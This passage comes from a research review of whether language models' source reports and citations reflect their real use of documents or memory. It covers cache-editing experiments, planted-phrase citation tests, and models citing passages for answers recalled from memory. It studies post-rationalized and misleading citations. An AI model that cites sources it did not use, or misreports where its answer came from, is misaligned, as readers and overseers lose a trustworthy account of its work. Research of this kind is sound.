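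Yu and colleagues also encountered the problem of backups. Replacing the state at the last token in one layer had almost no effect on the classifier, apparently because later layers recovered the information. Adding noise at every token had more effect, especially across several layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, noise in one late layer lowered the AUC by 0.001, and noise in seven late layers lowered it by 0.021.

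They state that their method "does not certify which source an individual generation used". A model can use a passage in the prompt even if it also saw that passage in training. An unfamiliar passage can also resemble training data closely enough to trigger recall.

Another reason the classifier can't settle the question is that it uses the difference between the two runs, which could come entirely from the run without the passage. Without a document, Model A recalls familiar material and guesses at the rest, so its closed-book states would differ between familiar and unfamiliar passages. The classifier could then separate the two groups perfectly, even though Model A never uses its memory when the document is there.

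## What the model says about its source: reports and citations

Most users can't measure a model's internal states, but they can ask the model where its answer came from (its reply is a *source report*) or read the citations that many systems attach to their answers. The model writes both, and either can be wrong. In the redundant case, checking the document won't reveal the error.

### Asking where the answer came from

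Afendulev and colleagues tested source reports in October 2026. They collected 155 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, book authors and similar subjects, and wrote several one-sentence documents for each. Four models with 7 to 32 billion weights received a document and a question, answered, and then had to name the source of their answer as either "context" (the document) or "knowledge" (their own). The models answered "Paris" whether the document was the sentence about Paris, Ottawa or snow, but they reported context for the Paris sentence and knowledge for the other two.

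A model could produce these sensible-looking reports in at least three ways. When asked about the source, it could check the document again for "Paris", compare the answer with what it learned in training, or use information it stored while answering.

To find out which, Afendulev and colleagues edited the models' *key-value cache*. As a model processes a text, every layer computes two lists of numbers for each token. The *key* helps determine how much attention later tokens give to this one, and the *value* is the information they take from it. The model stores both to avoid recomputing them for every new word. What it stores for a token depends on everything before that token, so the question "What is the capital of France?" leaves different keys and values after a document about Paris than after one about snow. Experimenters can change these stored numbers without changing the text.

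They made their edits after the model had answered and before asking it about the source. In one experiment, the model had answered "Tokyo" after reading a document that said Tokyo is the capital of France. They deleted the document's entries from the cache, or replaced them with the entries for an irrelevant sentence, and the model still reported context every time. They also gave the sentence about Paris to models that had already answered "Paris" without it, and those models still reported knowledge. The models could quote the new document, so they had access to it but weren't using it to produce the report.

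In another experiment, the researchers took two runs in which a model had answered "Paris", one with the sentence about Paris and one with the sentence about snow. They copied the keys and values for the question and answer from one run into the other, without changing the document or any other text. In all four models, every report changed to match the run the entries came from. A model whose document was about snow now reported context, and a model whose document named Paris reported knowledge. Copying entries between runs of the same kind changed nothing. With Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97.2–100% of reports followed the copied entries.

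So the report depends on a trace that the model leaves in the cache while it processes the question and writes the answer. This is encouraging, because such a trace might let the model tell whether it read or recalled the answer when the document and its memory agree, which it could never do just by comparing its answer with the document.

### What the trace records

The 100% figures don't measure accuracy, because Afendulev and colleagues kept a run only if the answer and the reported source were the ones they expected for that kind of document. For the sentence about Paris, they expected the model to report "context". This filter gave every edit a known starting point, but nobody had established that the answers about Paris came from the document. If a model had recalled "Paris" from memory with the sentence in its prompt and correctly reported "knowledge", they would have discarded the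 run.

They can't have discarded many such runs, since 92–100% qualified in almost every condition. The exception was one model that sometimes refused to answer when the document was irrelevant. The models nearly always report context when the document contains their answer, but we don't know how often those reports are right.

Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the trace may record that evidence was available, that the model used it, or both. The imaginary Models A and C from earlier show why this matters. Model A reads whenever its document gives an answer, while Model C reads only when that answer contradicts its memory.

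| Document and model | What the model does | Report if the trace records availability | Report if the trace records use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Paris, Model A | Reads | Context | Context |
| Names Paris, Model C | Recalls | Context | Knowledge |
| About snow, either model | Recalls | Knowledge | Knowledge |

The real models reported context as their source for the sentence about Paris and knowledge for the one about snow. That pattern rules out Model C with a trace of use, but it fits Model A with either kind of trace and Model C with a trace of availability. In the last case, the report would be wrong whenever the two sources agreed.

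Another difficulty is that the model had to choose "context" or "knowledge" even if it had used both sources or had no information about which it had used.

One of their additional experiments comes closer to separating whether a document is available from whether the model uses it. They gave two of the models the same false document under two instructions, one to follow a relevant document and the other warning that the document might be wrong. For 48.4% of the facts in OLMo-3-7B and 77.9% in Qwen3-8B, the model behaved as intended throughout, including answering "Tokyo" and reporting context under the first instruction, and answering "Paris" and reporting knowledge under the second. A relevant document was available both times, so its presence alone can't explain these reports. But the answer matched the document only under the first instruction, so the trace might record whether the two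 matched, and they always match in the redundant case.

Another experiment links the trace to the choice of source. Afendulev and colleagues calculated the average difference in stored values between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one. Adding or subtracting this difference after the answer could reverse almost every report. They then applied the same difference while the model was answering a question with a false document, always against the instruction in the prompt. This switched the answer from the document's to the memorized one in 71% of cases for OLMo and 51% for Qwen, and from the memorized one to the document's in 85% and 73%. Random changes of the same size switched at most 4% of answers in all conditions but one, where they switched 24%.

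This is the best evidence that the trace is related to the model's use of the document. The trace could still be a signal that the document is relevant, which would affect both the report and the choice of answer. The model might rely on this signal only when the sources disagree, as with the authority signal that Shih and colleagues found.

### What a faithful citation requires

A citation is like a source report that the model attaches to one statement without being asked. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *faithful* if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal impact on it. They call it *post-rationalization* when the model produces the answer from memory and then looks for a document that fits.

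The definition doesn't specify what kind of causal impact is needed. *Citation faithfulness* is often described as whether the model "really used" the document. Three reasonable ways of making this precise give different results when the model could also answer from memory. The table applies them to a citation of the sentence about Paris. Model B answers from memory whenever it can.

| Meaning of "causal impact" | Model A | Model B | Model C |
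|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the document changes the answer | No | No | No |
| Altering the document changes the answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model copied the answer from the document | Yes | No | No |

The first row is the but-for test, which counts the citation as unfaithful even if the model read "Paris" in the document and copied it. Some researchers have adopted this test. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) scores a citation by the probability of the claim with the document minus its probability without it. In its example, an assistant checks compliance with regulations and cites a paragraph, and the citation is valid only if removing that paragraph changes the assistant's decision. If the model has memorized the regulation, or if another paragraph repeats the rule, the citation would be invalid even though the model read the paragraph it cited.

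*SelfCite* (2025) tries to improve on this by also testing whether the cited sentences are sufficient. It sums two scores, one for how far the statement's probability falls when the cited sentences are removed and one for how well it holds up when only they remain. The probability with the full context cancels out, so the sum compares the statement's probability given only the cited sentences with its probability given everything except them.

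That doesn't help much here. With the earlier invented figures and the sentence about Paris as the only document, a model that knows the capital scores 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04, and one that doesn't know it scores 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92. The citation and its support are the same in both cases, and both models may have read the sentence. Keeping only the cited sentence doesn't test whether it is sufficient without the model's memory, because that memory is present in every run.

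Wallat and colleagues' own account is less strict than the but-for test. They suggest that if someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, a model that cited the document faithfully should either make a different statement or reach the same one differently, for example from memory. Model A meets this condition even if its answer stays the same when we delete the document, because it switches from reading to recalling. But an experimenter who sees only "Paris" both times can't observe that switch.

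### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested a different consequence of their definition, that adding an irrelevant document shouldn't change a citation if the answer stays the same. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-weight model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. For each question from Natural Questions, the model received five retrieved passages and wrote an answer. The researchers took a short cited phrase from that answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, and ran the question again.

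The model cited the planted passage for the phrase in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when it was a random passage about something else, in 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't yet cited it, and in 55% when the answer had already cited it for other information. Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common and affects up to 57% of citations.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about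 Ledger was still in the prompt.

The researchers added a control that the original test lacked by checking how often the model cites the passage when nothing has been planted in it. For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, this rate should be zero. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model always chose its most probable next word, so it would repeat its original answer. For random passages, they had to measure the rate, which was 0.2%.

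The control made a large difference for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. When the researchers counted any citation of the passage in the answer, the rate was 79–90% after planting and 100% without it, because they had chosen these passages for being cited. When they counted only citations attached to the planted statement, the rate after planting fell to 11–20%. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted phrase, so their 55% may not have this flaw, but they didn't run the comparison that would confirm it.

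Khan and Bhuyan's main results are for relevant passages that the answer hadn't cited. They also tested three search agents that other researchers had made from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. These are the percentages of cited statements for which the citation moved to the planted passage:

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
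|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

RAGTruth uses passages from the web, and the other three use Wikipedia. Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement. The only statistically significant difference from the original model was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but it could have missed smaller ones. The agents also worked from five fixed passages instead of running their own searches, so they might cite differently in normal use.

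The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since an agent earned the same reward whichever passage it cited. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to the training and penalising a model when its citation follows the planted words. That might well make models cite more carefully, but a model could pass the test by choosing better-matching passages without changing where it gets its answers.

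The rates are far below 57%, but the two studies used different models, prompts and ways of choosing the planted words. Wallat and colleagues also seem to have counted only answers in which the original phrase reappeared, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. The lower rates therefore don't show that the original ones were wrong.

### What a moved citation shows

*The Deterministic Horizon* describes the 57% as cases where the model generates an answer from memory and then selects a supporting citation. The planting test doesn't establish this. There are at least three ways in which the citation of Heath Ledger could have moved:

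- The model recalled his name and then looked for a passage containing the words it had written.
- It read his name in the article about him, and then attached a citation by matching words.
- It took the phrase from the cartoon summary, which by then contained it.

Only the first is post-rationalization as Wallat and colleagues define it. In the second, the answer came from a document, but not the cited one. In the third, the citation is accurate about where the words came from, even if the passage is a poor source. Khan and Bhuyan write that the model cited a source it hadn't used, but the test can't show that, because planting the words gave the model another place to find them. They acknowledge a similar objection. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the words were in the passage it cited.

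Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that their test assumes adding the planted text doesn't change what the model attends to or how it produces the answer. They say that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

A citation that stays where it was doesn't prove that the model used the cited passage, either. Suppose a model recalls every answer and then searches carefully for the passage that best supports it. It would keep citing the article about Ledger rather than the cartoon summary, so it would pass the test even though it was post-rationalizing every time. The test measures how easily matching words can mislead a model's choice of citation, which is useful to anyone who relies on citations, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

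Researchers could extend the test by repeating it with invented facts that the model can't have memorized. If citations moved just as often, memory would be an unlikely explanation for the movement.

Abbas and colleagues used another method that can identify answers from memory, but only by making the sources disagree. They replaced a number, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, the number must have come from memory. Across six models, this happened for 1.2–15.7% of the claims. In one case, the edited passages gave 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, but the model wrote 1037 and cited two of those passages.

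In the four larger models, 89–100% of these remembered claims had citations, about the same proportion as for claims that followed the passages. A citation is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't answer from memory. This result is stronger than the one from the planting test because the cited passages could not have supplied the numbers. But the rate of remembered claims depends on how implausible the false date is. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. In some of these cases the model sensibly rejected an absurd date, which wouldn't happen with a true document.

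Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect the remembered claims with software that checks whether a passage supports a statement, but it did no better than chance. They say this is because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect such checks to fail in the redundant case, but it doesn't explain this failure, since their edits had removed the right number from every passage. The software didn't detect that the numbers differed.

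### How a model decides to cite

If a model can choose a citation by matching words, the process that produces the citation may be partly separate from the one that produces the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for this separation inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model for the capital of Uganda. The prompt included a document, either "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." or an irrelevant sentence, and told the model to cite it only if it had used it. They then swapped internal states between the two runs and measured how much this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence.

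Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. Moving the internal state at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation, even though the word was the same in both runs. This state seems to mark the name as one that the document had already mentioned. The state at the answer word was not among the most important influences, though we might expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had just taken the answer from it.

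They could also change the citations with little effect on the answers. Strengthening the components involved by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations. Weakening a stricter selection of them by 40% removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations but slightly reduced accuracy.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that determines whether a model cites a source may run in parallel with the one that produces its answer. That doesn't mean the answer came from memory. They didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so "Kampala" could have come from the document while a separate process detected the repeated name and added the citation. They also studied only one model, mostly with very simple questions.

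Their finding makes it more plausible that source reports may rely on a mark like the one on "Uganda", which is in place before the model writes any of its answer and shows that a relevant document is available. The cache experiments fit this explanation. In three of the four models that Afendulev and colleagues tested, copying only the question's part of the cache changed 75–100% of reports, while copying only the answer's part changed 0–3%. The explanation is still far from certain, because the question's part of the cache includes the position where the model selects its first answer word, so it could also contain information about how the model made that selection.

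### Letting a model cite its own knowledge

Most citation systems let a model cite only documents, so a model that answers from memory must either omit the citation or attach a misleading one. Wallat and colleagues argue that a faithful model should then cite itself or leave the citation out.

*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that can cite both retrieved documents and the model's own knowledge. Each reference is either *external*, an extract from a retrieved document, or *internal*, a statement that the model writes from its own knowledge, with a confidence score. One question asks for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. A retrieved document places the signing in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, and the model adds that the Dutch capital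 is Amsterdam, with a confidence of 0.8. The answer cites both the document and the model's statement.

This works well when both sources are necessary, because a reader can see which part of the reasoning each one supports. It also lets a model answer more questions. When the answer was in the model's memory but not in the documents, Llama-3.1-8B trained this way was right 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the better of two methods that could cite only documents.

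The labels "internal" and "external" don't come from any measurement of what the model used. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers selected those with correct answers and references that supported them. Their "citation faithfulness" score also measures only whether the reference supports the answer. When both sources had the answer, the trained model's internal references scored 86% and its external ones 68%. But a model can easily make a reference it writes itself fit the answer, so the higher score doesn't mean internal references are more reliable reports of where the answer came from.

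The confidence score estimates how likely the recalled fact is to be true, because during training it was the share of the model's sampled passages on the subject that contained the right answer. A model could therefore be 99% confident about Paris and still have copied the word from the document.

Shen and colleagues found that models sometimes rewrite a document and present it as their own knowledge, which they call plagiarism. To measure it, they used questions that the documents answered but that the model had repeatedly failed to answer without them. On average, 5–15% of the references that the model presented as its own knowledge for these questions supported the answer, depending on the model and method. The model most likely rewrote the document in these cases, but the document might sometimes have prompted it to recall a fact it had already encoded, which would make its description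 of the source at least partly right.

Llama-3.1-8B tended to cite documents both when it had no stored knowledge of the answer and when that knowledge was strong. So when it cites only a document, we can't infer that it needed the document to answer.

Models can also distinguish their sources without special training when the sources disagree. In about a quarter of Abbas and colleagues' cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false date from the passages, mentioned the date it remembered, and wrote that the source seemed wrong. When the document is true, the model has no such reason to mention its memory.

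### A citation when either source is enough

Omitting the citation whenever the model might have used its memory would be a bad rule for the redundant case, because it would remove references from the best-known facts and readers would lose a convenient way to check them. Citing both sources would be as ambiguous as the label "mixed", although it looks more honest. Readers couldn't distinguish the two references after "Paris", where either source was enough, from the two after "Amsterdam", where the model needed both.

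The distinction Worledge and colleagues draw between corroborative and contributive attribution offers a better solution. In their framework, every attribution pairs part of an answer with a source that passes some test, and the test determines the kind of attribution. A citation format could therefore show which test the source has passed. "Document 1 supports this" is true of the sentence about Paris whether the model read the answer, recalled it or did both, but "This came from document 1" needs evidence beyond the model's own claim.

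For the answer "Paris", a truthful note might read, "Document 1 states this. The model also gives this answer without the document. It is unknown which source the model used here." The system that runs the model could fill in the second sentence by asking the question again without the document, rather than relying on the model's description of itself.
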